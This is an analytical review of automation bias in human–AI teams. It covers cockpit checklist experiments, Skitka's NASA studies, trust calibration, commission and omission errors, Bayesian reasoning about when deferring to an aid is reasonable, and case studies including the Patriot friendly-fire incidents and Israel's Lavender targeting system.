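# Automation bias in human–AI teams: deference to decision aids and trust after harmful recommendations

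## Decision aids, teams and trust: the background

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself. Psychologists studying airline cockpits named it in the 1990s, and researchers have since looked for it in hospitals, in armies and among people who ask chatbots for advice. It does the most damage when the cue is wrong, because the person who was supposed to catch the machine's mistakes passes them on.

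Most of the systems in this research are decision aids, which alert, diagnose or recommend while a person keeps the final decision. Examples include a program that marks a suspicious patch on a mammogram and a cockpit display that warns of an engine fire. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) explain in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that designers usually want such systems to guide attention, lighten mental workload or set out the options more clearly. The philosophers add that the risk comes only partly from technical faults, and partly from how people read and act on the guidance.

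### Aids, autopilots and teammates

An autopilot that holds an altitude differs from a decision aid because it moves the controls itself while the pilot supervises. Modern aircraft combine the two functions in one system. *Automation*, psychologist Skitka's final report to NASA on a series of experiments, lists flight management computers that calculate fuel-efficient routes and detect faults as well as fly the plane. The difference matters for studying errors. A person can refuse a decision aid's recommendation, so a researcher can check whether they looked at the other instruments before deciding, but a system that acts alone may never give them a chance to refuse.

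A human–AI team is one or more people and an AI system that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. The AI teammate both advises and acts. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues simulated a military mission in which a robot led the way and warned the person behind it of danger. The warning was advice the person could ignore, but the robot had already decided the route.

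Airlines developed crew resource management about forty years ago, after accidents that investigators blamed on the crew. It teaches pilots to draw on the opinions and abilities of everyone on board. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, extends the approach to machines. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, describes teams as groups whose members have a good deal of autonomy and do not fully control one another, so that coordination has to emerge from their interaction. A team in this sense is more than a person with a good tool. The committee also warns against assuming that team members share a goal. For example, a soldier may want to keep civilians safe while a system on the same team gives priority to completing the mission.

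Most experiments on automation bias use decision aids, while studies of how people judge a harmful choice tend to use simulated teammates. Results from one setting may therefore not apply to the other.

### How the research began in the cockpit

Investigators had attributed many aviation accidents to human error, and the industry and its safety agencies responded by automating flight systems. Skitka accepts that the resulting aids are generally accurate and that automated aircraft fly safely, but she is concerned that pilots who rely on the aids indiscriminately can make errors that were not possible in older cockpits. According to Mosier, in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, new technology also changed the cues that pilots judge by, and good judgement came to depend more on analysis and less on intuition. Pilots now had to check whether their indications were consistent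 with one another.

Checklists were an early test case for research on decision aids. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, described them as indispensable decision aids on the flight deck and noted that their improper use had played a part in several recent accidents. An electronic checklist can track the items a crew has skipped. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, compared two electronic designs with a paper checklist in a NASA flight simulator.

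Both electronic versions appeared on touch-sensitive screens. In the manual version, a pilot touched each item after dealing with it. The system then sensed whether the item was complete (for example, whether the flaps were at 25 degrees) and turned it amber if it wasn't. The automatic version scanned the whole list as soon as the crew called it up and showed completed items in green, so the pilots dealt only with the rest. It could sense about 70% of the items.

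Twenty-four pilots from one large American airline formed twelve two-person crews, which were randomly assigned to three groups of four crews. After a day of training, they flew several short legs. On the last one, out of San Francisco, the simulator staged a bird strike just after takeoff. An engine-fire warning lit up and sounded for nine seconds, but no other instrument showed a fire. Both engines lost power, but the right engine was in much worse condition and produced very little thrust, so a crew that shut down the left engine was switching off the better one.

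Researchers, including Jovchevski and colleagues, usually report the result in percentages, with 75% of the pilots who had an automated checklist shutting down the wrong engine, against 25% of those with a traditional one. In crews, one of the four with a paper checklist shut down the wrong (left) engine, as did five of the eight with an electronic checklist of either kind. The 75% fits three of the four crews with the automatic version, which would leave two of four for the manual version. The contrast between 75% and 25% would then be a difference of two crews.

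Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. If the checklist made no difference, four of the eight crews in the comparison would have shut down the left engine whichever one they used. There are 70 ways to divide eight crews into two groups of four, and 34 of them, just under half, would split those four crews three to one or four to zero. The study is a reason to look for an effect, but it cannot establish one by itself.

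The usual retelling also seems to misdescribe the checklist's role. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the automated checklist erroneously advised pilots to shut down the engine and that the pilots complied. This fits poorly with the set-up, in which the electronic checklists displayed the steps of a procedure and sensed which ones the crew had completed, while the alarm came from a separate warning. In Mosier and colleagues' view, the errors arose because such a checklist encourages crews to read the aircraft's state from the list instead of the instruments, and so to gather less information. The crews that kept both engines running did discuss more information about the aircraft's condition. Mosier and colleagues drew the same conclusion about crews that performed checklist steps from memory, so on their reading the danger comes from following any procedure too automatically, with or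 without a computer.

Whether a crew shut down an engine is a clear but narrow measure of performance, and the crews with the automatic checklist did not do worse on every measure. All twelve crews landed safely. An experienced pilot who observed from inside the cockpit gave the automatic-checklist crews the highest marks for communication and decision making (4.3 out of 5, against 3.9 for the paper crews). Five of the six crews that got back on the ground soonest had an electronic checklist, and a quick return is arguably the best response to a bird strike at takeoff.

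This mistake also happens outside simulators. In January 1989 the pilot of a British Midland Boeing 737 shut down the wrong engine before a crash that killed 47 passengers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine in British Crash, Probers Find*. Investigators appeared to discount faulty instruments or wiring as the cause and gave no specific explanation for the pilot's action.

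Electronic checklists remained in use despite the criticism, and for good reasons. Boorman (2001), of Boeing, argued in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* that they reduce or eliminate several errors that crews make with paper, such as skipping a line or a whole list. Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, were designing a new automated checklist for in-flight problems, where time pressure and stress make a checklist most useful. Even a useful aid, however, can change what its users check.

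### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the willingness to be vulnerable to an agent's decisions in the expectation that the agent will help one reach one's goal. This definition follows Kox and colleagues, who add that the situation must involve uncertainty and risk. Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude to the system. The fact that the crews shut down the left engine therefore does not show by itself that they trusted the checklist too much.

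Skitka found that students relied on a decision aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. She gave them a simplified flying task and a monitoring aid that prompted them about events, and told them that the aid was fallible but their gauges and other instruments were always accurate. The aid's directives were correct 94% of the time, while the students' average guess was about 82%. Six times during the session, the aid directed them to do something that the instruments contradicted, and on average they obeyed it about four of those times. A guess of 82% still shows some trust in the aid, but the students had reason to trust the instruments more.

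Trust without reliance is more familiar. A radiologist may think highly of a diagnostic program and still read an easy scan without it, because she is confident in her own reading or because opening the program takes longer than reading the scan. John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review of research on trust in automation set out a framework that allows for such cases by treating trust as one of several causes of reliance. As the National Academies committee summarises it, trust combines with self-confidence and other attitudes to shape what a person intends to do, and workload and task demands then help determine what the person does.

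The committee points out that many researchers have nonetheless defined or measured trust as reliance or compliance. This makes some results hard to interpret. A count of how often people followed an aid measures reliance, which may reflect fatigue or a heavy workload as much as any belief about the machine. A questionnaire comes closer to measuring trust as an attitude, but it cannot by itself predict what people will do under pressure.

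Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities, and many researchers regard it as the main source of automation bias. People can also trust too little. Jovchevski and colleagues point to work on the "disuse" of automation, where operators neglect a system that would outperform manual methods, and on algorithm aversion, where people avoid a program after seeing it err, even though it outperforms human judgement.

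The National Academies committee reports conflicting results on whether better calibration of trust improves performance. One reason is that calibration only helps when the person and the machine fail on different cases. A doctor who misreads exactly the same scans as a program gains nothing from knowing how accurate the program is. It can also make sense to rely on a system that is worse at a task than the person, if handing over the task frees attention for something more important. An aid that is right 94 times in 100 deserves a good deal of trust, but even a well-calibrated user can't tell from that figure which six answers to reject.

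### What people judge when they judge a system

Trust in an agent depends on a prior judgement about it, which psychologists call perceived trustworthiness. Kox and colleagues divide this judgement into three parts, following a widely used model of trust by Mayer and colleagues. Ability is the skill, competence and knowledge the task requires. Benevolence is the extent to which the agent's priorities and motives align with one's own, including a real interest in one's welfare. Integrity means holding to principles one finds acceptable.

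An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. If a scout fails to notice a threat and the person following it is injured, the scout looks less able. If it recognises the threat and takes the fast route anyway, the same injury may leave it looking entirely able but indifferent to the person.

Some researchers object to calling machines benevolent because the word implies intentions. Kox and colleagues hold that AI agents have no intentions and that the priorities in an agent's choices reflect how its developers programmed it. They still use the word because robots are gaining authority to make decisions that put one person's interests ahead of another's, and because people may judge such decisions on more than competence.

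Lee and See had offered counterparts for automation that avoid the language of motives: performance, process and purpose. Performance is how well the system does its task, and it corresponds to ability. Process is the way the system works, which sits most naturally beside integrity. Purpose is what the designers built the system for, and its closest human counterpart is benevolence. (Kox and colleagues list the terms in an order that would pair benevolence with process, and they note that some later researchers use the two sets as synonyms, so the matching is looser than it looks.)

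Kox and colleagues illustrate purpose with a security robot that patrols a parking lot to prevent break-ins. Even if the robot detects suspicious behaviour very well, people may mistrust it and the company that deployed it because its design puts security ahead of their privacy. More accurate detection would not address that complaint and could make it worse. The National Academies committee describes a related difficulty in military teams, where people may distrust a system that performs well because it acts on a wider range of information than they can see, and its actions then conflict with what they know.

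Since the cockpit studies, experimenters have investigated why people follow decision aids that are wrong. Much less research examines how people interpret an aid's decision after following it has caused harm. As recently as 2025, Kox and colleagues described the contrast between harm from a machine's error and harm from its choice as largely unexplored. Evidence that someone deferred to a recommendation does not show whether that person will later see the harm as a malfunction, a reasonable risk or a sign that the system was serving someone else's priorities.

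## What counts as automation bias

In a 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined automation bias as the errors that result from using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Jovchevski and colleagues). By this definition, an error made by following a decision aid doesn't by itself show that the person was biased.

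### The parts of the definition

An automated cue is anything the system presents to its user, such as an alarm or a recommended dose. The absence of an alarm can also be a cue, because an operator may take it to mean that all is well. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that saves effort and usually gives an acceptable answer. The most important word is "replacement". A pilot who hears an alarm and then checks the instruments is using the cue as a reason to gather information, while one who acts at once is using it instead of that information. Seeking and processing are separate activities, so a person can go wrong by not looking for information or by giving too little weight to what they find.

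The error must also result from the shortcut, so some mistakes that people make while using an aid do not count as automation bias. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) discusses a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, while a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back for tests. The program's output can replace the radiologist's own work in two ways. She may cut the search short because she expects the program to mark anything important, or she may drop a plan to recall a patient because the program marked nothing, although its designers meant the marks only to draw attention.

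A program can also contribute to errors by adding to the workload of people who aren't following its advice. A more sensitive program usually produces more false marks, which take time to examine and dismiss. An overloaded radiologist may then miss a tumour even where the program's advice was correct.

A single slip is also weak evidence of a bias, so in practice a researcher needs to see a pattern across many decisions or many people before concluding that there is one. Jovchevski and colleagues describe two philosophical accounts of bias. The first treats a bias as an assumption that narrows down the possibilities when the evidence leaves several open, and such an assumption may be harmless or even indispensable. The second treats it as a systematic departure from a standard of correct reasoning. The 1998 definition has elements of both, since the shortcut it describes is often useful but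 it counts only the errors.

### Omission and commission errors

Skitka's simplified flying task illustrates both kinds of error. Participants watched a set of gauges and had to press a reset button whenever three of them entered a red zone together. A monitoring aid normally told them when to press it. Participants made an omission error when they failed to respond to red gauges because the aid had not prompted them. They made a commission error when they followed the aid's directive to reset while the gauges were normal, either without checking it or despite other available evidence.

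Omission errors are harder to attribute to the aid because people miss events in any monitoring task, whereas a commission error of this kind requires a directive from the aid. Skitka therefore needed a second group that did the same task unaided, to see how many events people would have missed anyway. She scored an omission only when the participant made no response at all, since even a wrong button press showed that the person had noticed something.

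Some researchers describe the same behaviour using the terms "compliance" and "reliance". Alberdi and colleagues cite work by Meyer in which compliance means acting on a warning and reliance means doing nothing because no warning has come. Undue compliance leads to commission errors, and undue reliance leads to omission errors. "Reliance" in its wider sense covers both behaviours.

### Evidence within reach

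Suppose a pilot follows a wrong navigation instruction. Jovchevski and colleagues would count this as automation bias if the flight instruments visibly disagreed with the instruction, but not if nothing available to the pilot contradicted it.

Automation bias involves using a decision aid in place of a vigilant search for information, so whether an error counts depends on whether contrary evidence existed. If none existed, a vigilant search would have found nothing, so skipping it did not cause the error. When such evidence exists, researchers can also check whether the person consulted it.

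The 1998 definition counts only errors, so it misses the bias whenever the aid is right. A doctor who approves every recommended prescription without reading it will be correct as often as the software is, and the definition applies only when the software is wrong. Mary Cummings, who studies military decision aids, wrote a definition in 2004 that puts more weight on conduct. Under her definition, automation bias occurs when a person "disregards or does not search for contradictory information" because they accept the computer's solution as correct. This arguably covers the doctor even when the software is right.

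Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if the person could have recognised it as contradictory, given the expertise their job requires and "optimal cognitive effort". They call this inferential access. The person need not have actually seen the evidence, since that requirement would excuse anyone who never looked. But information that is technically available does not qualify if poor design or a heavy workload makes it unreasonably hard to obtain. Otherwise, a nurse would be at fault for not opening a technical log that takes an hour to read.

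This standard is sensible, but it makes the boundary of automation bias hard to locate. In a review that Jovchevski and colleagues draw on, Parasuraman and Manzey list workload and time constraints among the factors that affect how much automation bias occurs. Jovchevski and colleagues accept this, but also hold that an unreasonable workload can mean an error isn't automation bias. Pressure would then increase the bias up to some point, beyond which errors would no longer count as bias. That point depends on how much checking an employer can fairly demand, which is partly a moral question. Two researchers who watched the same nurse miss the same warning could disagree about whether she was biased because they disagree about her working conditions.

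### Weak and strong automation bias

Skitka's definition of a commission error includes both following a directive without verifying it and following it despite contrary indications. Jovchevski and colleagues extend this distinction to cases where the system gives no directive. They define weak automation bias as following the aid without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it, and strong automation bias as attending to that evidence but following the aid anyway.

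Their example of the weak form is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which medical students using simulated prescribing software accepted wrong advice partly because they looked up less of the information that could have shown it was wrong. Their example of the strong form is a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without an AI program. Some of them replaced a correct estimate with the program's wrong one.

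"Weak" and "strong" describe how far the person engaged with the evidence, not how much harm results. A doctor who never opens a patient's allergy record can do as much harm as one who reads it and overrules it. Jovchevski and colleagues still think the two forms deserve different criticism. They regard the weak form as negligence, at least where the stakes are high and checking is part of the job. The strong form involves epistemic deference, treating another's judgement as more authoritative than one's own because of its source.

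The line between the two is less clear in practice. For Jovchevski and colleagues, attending to evidence can mean anything from registering it to weighing it and reaching a judgement. They cite Parasuraman and Manzey's observation that there is little evidence on what happens between those points. People who make commission errors may give the aid's information more weight than their own, or they may neglect information that they have technically attended to. In an eye-tracking record, a pilot who looks at a gauge without taking in the reading would appear strongly biased, but her mistake is much closer to not looking. The pathologists are a better example because they had formed their own estimates, which the program could then displace.

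An expert who replaces her own assessment with an aid's recommendation may still be acting reasonably. In the pathology study, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment 67 times, and in 29 of those cases the change made the estimate more accurate. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the other 38 as automation bias. They reject the objection that deferring is always rational for an expert with little confidence in her own estimate. But sorting the cases by outcome can still mislabel reasonable deference as bias, because an expert can have good reason to accept advice that turns out to be wrong.

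### Complacency, disuse and aversion

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less well than the same task done by hand. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, cite Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote in an email that he had driven past exits because he was immersed in emails or calls. McNeill was supposed to supervise Autopilot while it steered, so his lapse was a failure to monitor. Kahn and colleagues discuss the lapse as automation bias, which they define broadly as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system.

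Complacency and automation bias overlap most in omission errors. A pilot who misses a slow drift in altitude because no alert sounded has monitored the autopilot poorly and has also taken the lack of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong. Commission errors are easier to tell apart from complacency because the person acts on the aid's suggestion. The difference is clearest in strong automation bias, where the person has looked at the evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treats complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. In the studies they reviewed, complacency appeared when other tasks competed for the operator's attention.

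"Complacency" also implies that the operator is at fault. Alberdi and colleagues cite Moray's argument that the fault often lies with the tool, and work by Wickens and Dixon on operators who know that an aid is unreliable but depend on it to save attention for other tasks. The mammography research gives some support to these doubts about the term. Alberdi and colleagues found signs of automation bias that they could not attribute to complacency. These signs could coexist with the radiologists' reported mistrust of the program, since a person can distrust a tool and still search less carefully when it is on.

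People also rely on automation too little. They may neglect a system that works well (disuse) or avoid one after seeing it fail (algorithm aversion). Over-reliance and under-reliance need not be fixed traits. The same driver might follow a navigation system onto a closed road and then reject its better routes for a month.

Cases of rejected advice need to be classified as carefully as cases of accepted advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues discuss the shooting as a case of bias against automation (algorithm aversion). The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The crew were under extreme stress and do not seem to have recognised what the system was showing them. If they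 misread the display, they did not reject its advice, so the shooting is a doubtful example of algorithm aversion.

People sometimes defer to a decision aid for reasons that have little to do with how reliable they think it is. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable at predicting future behaviour but still preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risks attached to their decisions. A judge who follows a score for that reason is responding to an incentive, though she may do a defendant as much harm as a judge who believes the score.

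### When following the aid is reasonable

A person should sometimes follow an aid against other evidence, and a simple calculation shows when. Suppose two options are equally likely beforehand. The aid recommends one, and another source, such as a gauge or the person's own judgement, supports the other. The aid is right with probability *a*, the other source is right with probability *g*, and their errors are independent.

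Since the sources disagree and there are only two options, exactly one source is right. Either the aid is right and the other source is wrong, which has probability *a*(1 − *g*), or the reverse, which has probability *g*(1 − *a*). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the aid is right, given the disagreement, is:

*a*(1 − *g*) / [*a*(1 − *g*) + *g*(1 − *a*)]

| Accuracy of the aid (*a*) | Accuracy of the other source (*g*) | Probability that the aid is right when they disagree |
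|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 / 0.26, about 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.08 / 0.26, about 0.31 |
| any value below 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, 100 decisions would produce about 26 disagreements, and the aid would be right in 18 of them. Someone who always followed the aid would make eight errors in these cases, compared with 18 for someone who always followed the other source. Yet each of the eight errors would look like strong automation bias, because the person saw contrary evidence and still followed the aid when it was wrong. An experiment that showed this person only those eight cases would make a sensible policy look like blind obedience.

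Skitka avoided this problem by using instruments that were always accurate, which puts her experiment in the last row. She describes following the instruments as the rational response. All the participants who had an aid recalled afterwards that the instruments were accurate. Few sources are perfect outside the laboratory, and the case for calling someone biased weakens as *g* falls towards *a*.

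The calculation also assumes that the two options were equally likely to begin with. Take an alarm that is right 90% of the time and an instrument that is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is a fire, and suppose that only one flight in 100 on which a pilot might face this choice involves a real fire. If the alarm reports a fire and the instrument doesn't, the probability of a fire is only about 2%, although the alarm is the more accurate of the two. (The pilot may still be right to act, since ignoring a real fire would be disastrous.)

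The British Post Office scandal shows how much the starting odds matter. Kahn and colleagues report that a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. Those who relied on the system accepted its figures despite substantial evidence of error, and even though it was unlikely that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

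Whether the two sources err independently matters less to the verdict. If both tend to fail on the same cases, the figure of 0.69 changes, but the more accurate source is still more likely to be right. A more practical difficulty is that *a* should be the aid's accuracy on the kind of case at hand. If a program reads most scans well but does badly on one type of tissue, a radiologist who knows this should use the lower figure for scans of that tissue.

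None of this applies to someone who never looked at the other source, because that person doesn't know there is a disagreement. Weak automation bias depends instead on whether looking would have been worth the trouble. If a check is certain to catch any error, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the aid is wrong, multiplied by the harm from the mistake, exceeds the effort of checking. With an aid that is right 94% of the time, like Skitka's, a mistake has to be about 17 times as bad as the effort of a check before checking every time makes sense. Checking a drug dose is easily worthwhile if it takes half a minute, while checking the spelling in a note to a friend probably isn't.

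### Hard cases

A person with no second source cannot show automation bias in this sense. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot which of two unfamiliar mushrooms is edible and has no one else to ask. Her own guess would be right half the time, so *g* is 0.5 and the formula reduces to *a*. The chatbot's answer is the best evidence she has about which mushroom to choose. Eating either one would still be foolish unless *a* were extremely high, but the mistake would be overtrust or recklessness. If she were a mycologist with a field guide, eating the mushroom the chatbot picked could be a case of weak automation bias, because she could have checked the answer and understood what she found.

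Jovchevski and colleagues likewise accept that deference can be rational when a system is reliably and significantly better than people at a task that people can't verify in a reasonable time, or at all. They add that human intervention might even be undesirable in such cases.

#### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot can identify an aircraft and fire on it automatically, or, in semi-automatic mode, identify it and leave the decision to fire to an operator. Kahn and colleagues report that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and that critics said the training drilled crews by rote instead of exercising their judgement. In some of the friendly-fire incidents, however, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed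 an attack on a misidentified target.

An incident can be a commission error only if a human confirmed the attack. When the system fires by itself, nobody has followed a recommendation, although someone may have failed to stop it. When an operator did confirm the attack, the automated cue is easy to identify, and the remaining question is what evidence contradicted it. Jovchevski and colleagues say that the operators followed the system's classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. Those errors were a reason to trust the system less in general, but not yet evidence that a particular aircraft was friendly.

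An operator could have looked for more specific evidence. According to Kahn and colleagues, someone identifying an aircraft by hand on the Patriot considers its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to a coded radio query used to identify friendly aircraft. The automatic mode uses the same information, so a manual check could catch a mistake in how the software had interpreted the data, but not a fault in the signal itself. Time also limited such checks, since Army instructions warned that operators had very little time to decide about incoming ballistic missiles.

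The semi-automatic shootings are therefore plausible cases of automation bias. They are clear cases only if an operator could have found and understood the contrary evidence in the time available. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and technical failures, including faults in the software, displays and operating procedures. Automation bias may explain why an operator approved a bad classification, but not why the system produced it.

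#### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli military system that processes intelligence about people in Gaza. Abraham, in *Israel is using AI to direct its bombing terror campaign*, reported that the army had used it to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. According to the passage from his investigation in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), officers could adopt the system's lists early in the war without having to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male.

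The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this picture. In a statement quoted in Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), they describe Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and deny that it is a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. They also say, in a response quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, that their analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully settle the matter without access to the military's systems.

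If analysts did approve targets within seconds, Jovchevski and colleagues would not count this as automation bias to the extent that the analysts could not reasonably have had time to verify a target or act on what they found. The contrary evidence would then not have been accessible to them, and the resulting deaths would be examples of "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of a decision aid. This reading usefully directs attention to whoever set the pace of approvals.

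Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, argues, by contrast, that Lavender does illustrate automation bias, which he describes as "an impulsive deference to a mechanistic calculation of what constitutes a target". In his account, time pressure makes people more deferential and so helps to produce the bias. He doesn't think this excuses the institution. His larger argument is that the human who approves each target provides an alibi for what is in effect automated killing.

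The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Downey's does not require accessible evidence. It also depends on whether analysts who weren't required to check targets could still have done so, which the reports leave unclear. If an analyst could have opened the intelligence file but spent only 20 seconds on the target because nobody asked for more, that fits weak automation bias even on the stricter definition. But The Conversation also cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence officer said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", and an analyst in that position had no real opportunity to check.

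Some evidence suggests that checking was possible when the army allowed time for it. According to Fortune (2024), the military had historically permitted assassinations only after a thorough assessment found the target to be a senior Hamas operative. An analyst can compare Lavender's output with other intelligence about a man without knowing why the software marked him, even though Human Rights Watch, in *Gaza*, calls the process behind that output "technically impossible to scrutinize".

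Elliott argues that the pace of the bombing made careful review implausible. The air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting decisions at any one time. By those figures, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target. That is very little time for a decision to kill, though far more than 20 seconds, and the estimate covers only the lawyers, not the analysts who approved Lavender's suggestions. Cox, a former military lawyer who replied to the article, objected that not every target file needs a lawyer's review and that claims from unnamed sources call for caution.

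On the available evidence, the answer depends on whether the analysts had time to check. If they had the time and the files but did not check, they would show weak automation bias, and their commanders would share the blame for not requiring it. If the queue allowed only 20 seconds per target, the analysts were carrying out a policy of not checking, and the main responsibility would lie with the people who adopted it.

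## How automation bias is measured, and how large it is

An incident such as the Patriot shootings can show that an operator approved a wrong classification, but not whether the operator would have done better without the system. Measuring automation bias therefore requires comparing people who use the system with people who face the same events without it.

Suppose 40% of radiologists using a program overlook a tumour that the program failed to mark. If 40% of radiologists reading the same scan without the program also overlook it, the tumour is simply hard to see. If only 5% do, the program's failure to mark it probably caused most of the misses. Both groups need to read the same scans because a program may well fail on unusual cases, which people can also find harder than average.

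Some researchers give one group an aid and let another group work alone. Others have each person work both with and without the aid, which cancels out differences in skill but lets practice or fatigue affect the results. In some trials everyone has an aid and only the quality of its advice varies, so researchers can't tell how people would have done alone.

Researchers can also measure checking directly. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, recorded how long participants spent on each level of the display, how often they clicked and how many pages they visited. These measures can show when people accept correct advice without checking it, which a count of errors can't. But they can conflict. Participants who had been made aware of system errors clicked more on one level of the display than the control group (33 times against 28, on average) but spent about half as long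 there (121 seconds against 234), so it isn't obvious which group checked more carefully.

### Skitka's first experiment

Half of the 80 students in Skitka's first NASA experiment had the monitoring aid, and the other half did the same flying task without it. Each student completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes. Besides watching the gauges, they used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. The aid failed to report six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on another six. Skitka calls it 94% reliable for each type of error, which makes it 88% reliable overall.

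The students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3%), while those with the aid missed 2.44 (41%). Both groups faced the same events, so the events' difficulty cannot explain the gap. Skitka concluded that having the aid made people less vigilant.

The aided students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis obeyed all six, and only one obeyed none. The result was similar in Skitka's next experiment, on crews of one or two people, where a different group of students obeyed an average of 3.25 out of six.

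The discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided students an accuracy of 65% on the six unannounced events, but they missed an average of 2.44, which makes their accuracy 59%. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), which describes the published version of the study, gives miss rates of 41% with the aid and 3% without it, which match the averages, and an error rate of 65% on the wrong directives. Skitka's report therefore seems to have put that commission error rate where the accuracy on unannounced events should be.

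In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), *Does automation bias decision-making?*, students with a very reliable but imperfect aid averaged 88.67 correct responses across all 100 events, and students without one averaged 83.68. According to the abstract, participants without automation outperformed those with the aid, which is true of the events the aid got wrong but not overall.

### When an aid stops being worth having

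The overall scores combine a modest benefit on many events with a large loss on a few.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 | gain of 12.7 percentage points |
| 12 that the aid got wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 | loss of 51.6 percentage points |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | gain of 5.0 percentage points |

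These figures make it possible to estimate how often an aid like this one could fail before people would do better without it. Skitka did not make this calculation, and it is only arithmetic on her averages. If *p* is the share of events that the aid gets wrong, its net effect in percentage points is:

12.7(1 − *p*) − 51.6*p*

This equals zero when *p* is 12.7 / 64.3, or about 0.2, which means the aid would stop helping once it failed on about one event in five. In the experiment it failed on 12 events in 100, so it still helped overall.

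The aided students scored about 38 points lower than the unaided group when the aid failed to flag an event, and about 65 points lower when it gave a wrong directive. An aid that failed only by missing events could therefore fail on about one event in four before it became useless, compared with about one in six for an aid that failed only by giving wrong directives.

The calculation assumes that people would keep behaving the same way as the aid got worse, which is unlikely. Students who guessed that the aid gave more wrong directives obeyed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), although Skitka's text describes the opposite relationship. People who noticed frequent failures would probably check more often, which would reduce the losses. But they might also ignore some good advice, so the break-even point could move in either direction.

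It also assumes that every mistake is equally harmful. In the experiment, the benefit would disappear if a mistake on one of the 12 events that the aid got wrong were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one of the other 88. This could easily happen in a real cockpit, where an unannounced engine fault may be far more dangerous than a late radio call.

The loss of 51.6 points is itself a rough figure. Only a correct response counted on the 88 ordinary events, while any response counted on the unannounced ones. This probably helps explain why the unaided students scored 97% on the ordinary events and only 82% on the unannounced ones. They never saw the six wrong directives, and they also appear to have received full marks on those events.

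The aid made students somewhat more accurate on the events it announced, but it did not detectably free up attention for the rest of the task. Students with and without the aid followed the moving target about equally well and found the experiment equally difficult.

### Prescribing alerts

The next large test of this kind was in medicine and used tasks closer to real work. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was clearly unsafe for them. The software correctly warned about that medicine in three cases and gave no alerts in another three. In the remaining three, it failed to warn about the unsafe medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one.

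The students could open a standard drug reference from the same screen. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the reference and follow it if it disagreed with an alert. The students therefore had access to contrary evidence, as the stricter definitions of automation bias require.

Without alerts, the students missed the unsafe medicine in 49% of cases. Correct alerts reduced this to 8%, while faulty software raised it to 78%. The students withheld a safe medicine in 7% of cases without alerts and in 64% when a false alarm flagged it as dangerous.

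| Mistake | Unaided | With an aid that fails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing an event in the flying task | 3% | 41% | 38 points |
| Missing an unsafe prescription | 49% | 78% | 29 points |
| Withholding a safe medicine | 7% | 64% | 57 points |

The miss rate with the faulty software was 78%, almost twice the 41% in Skitka's flying task, but most of those misses would have happened without the software. The software added 29 percentage points, less than the 38 added by Skitka's aid. False alarms raised the error rate more, because students working alone rarely rejected a safe medicine.

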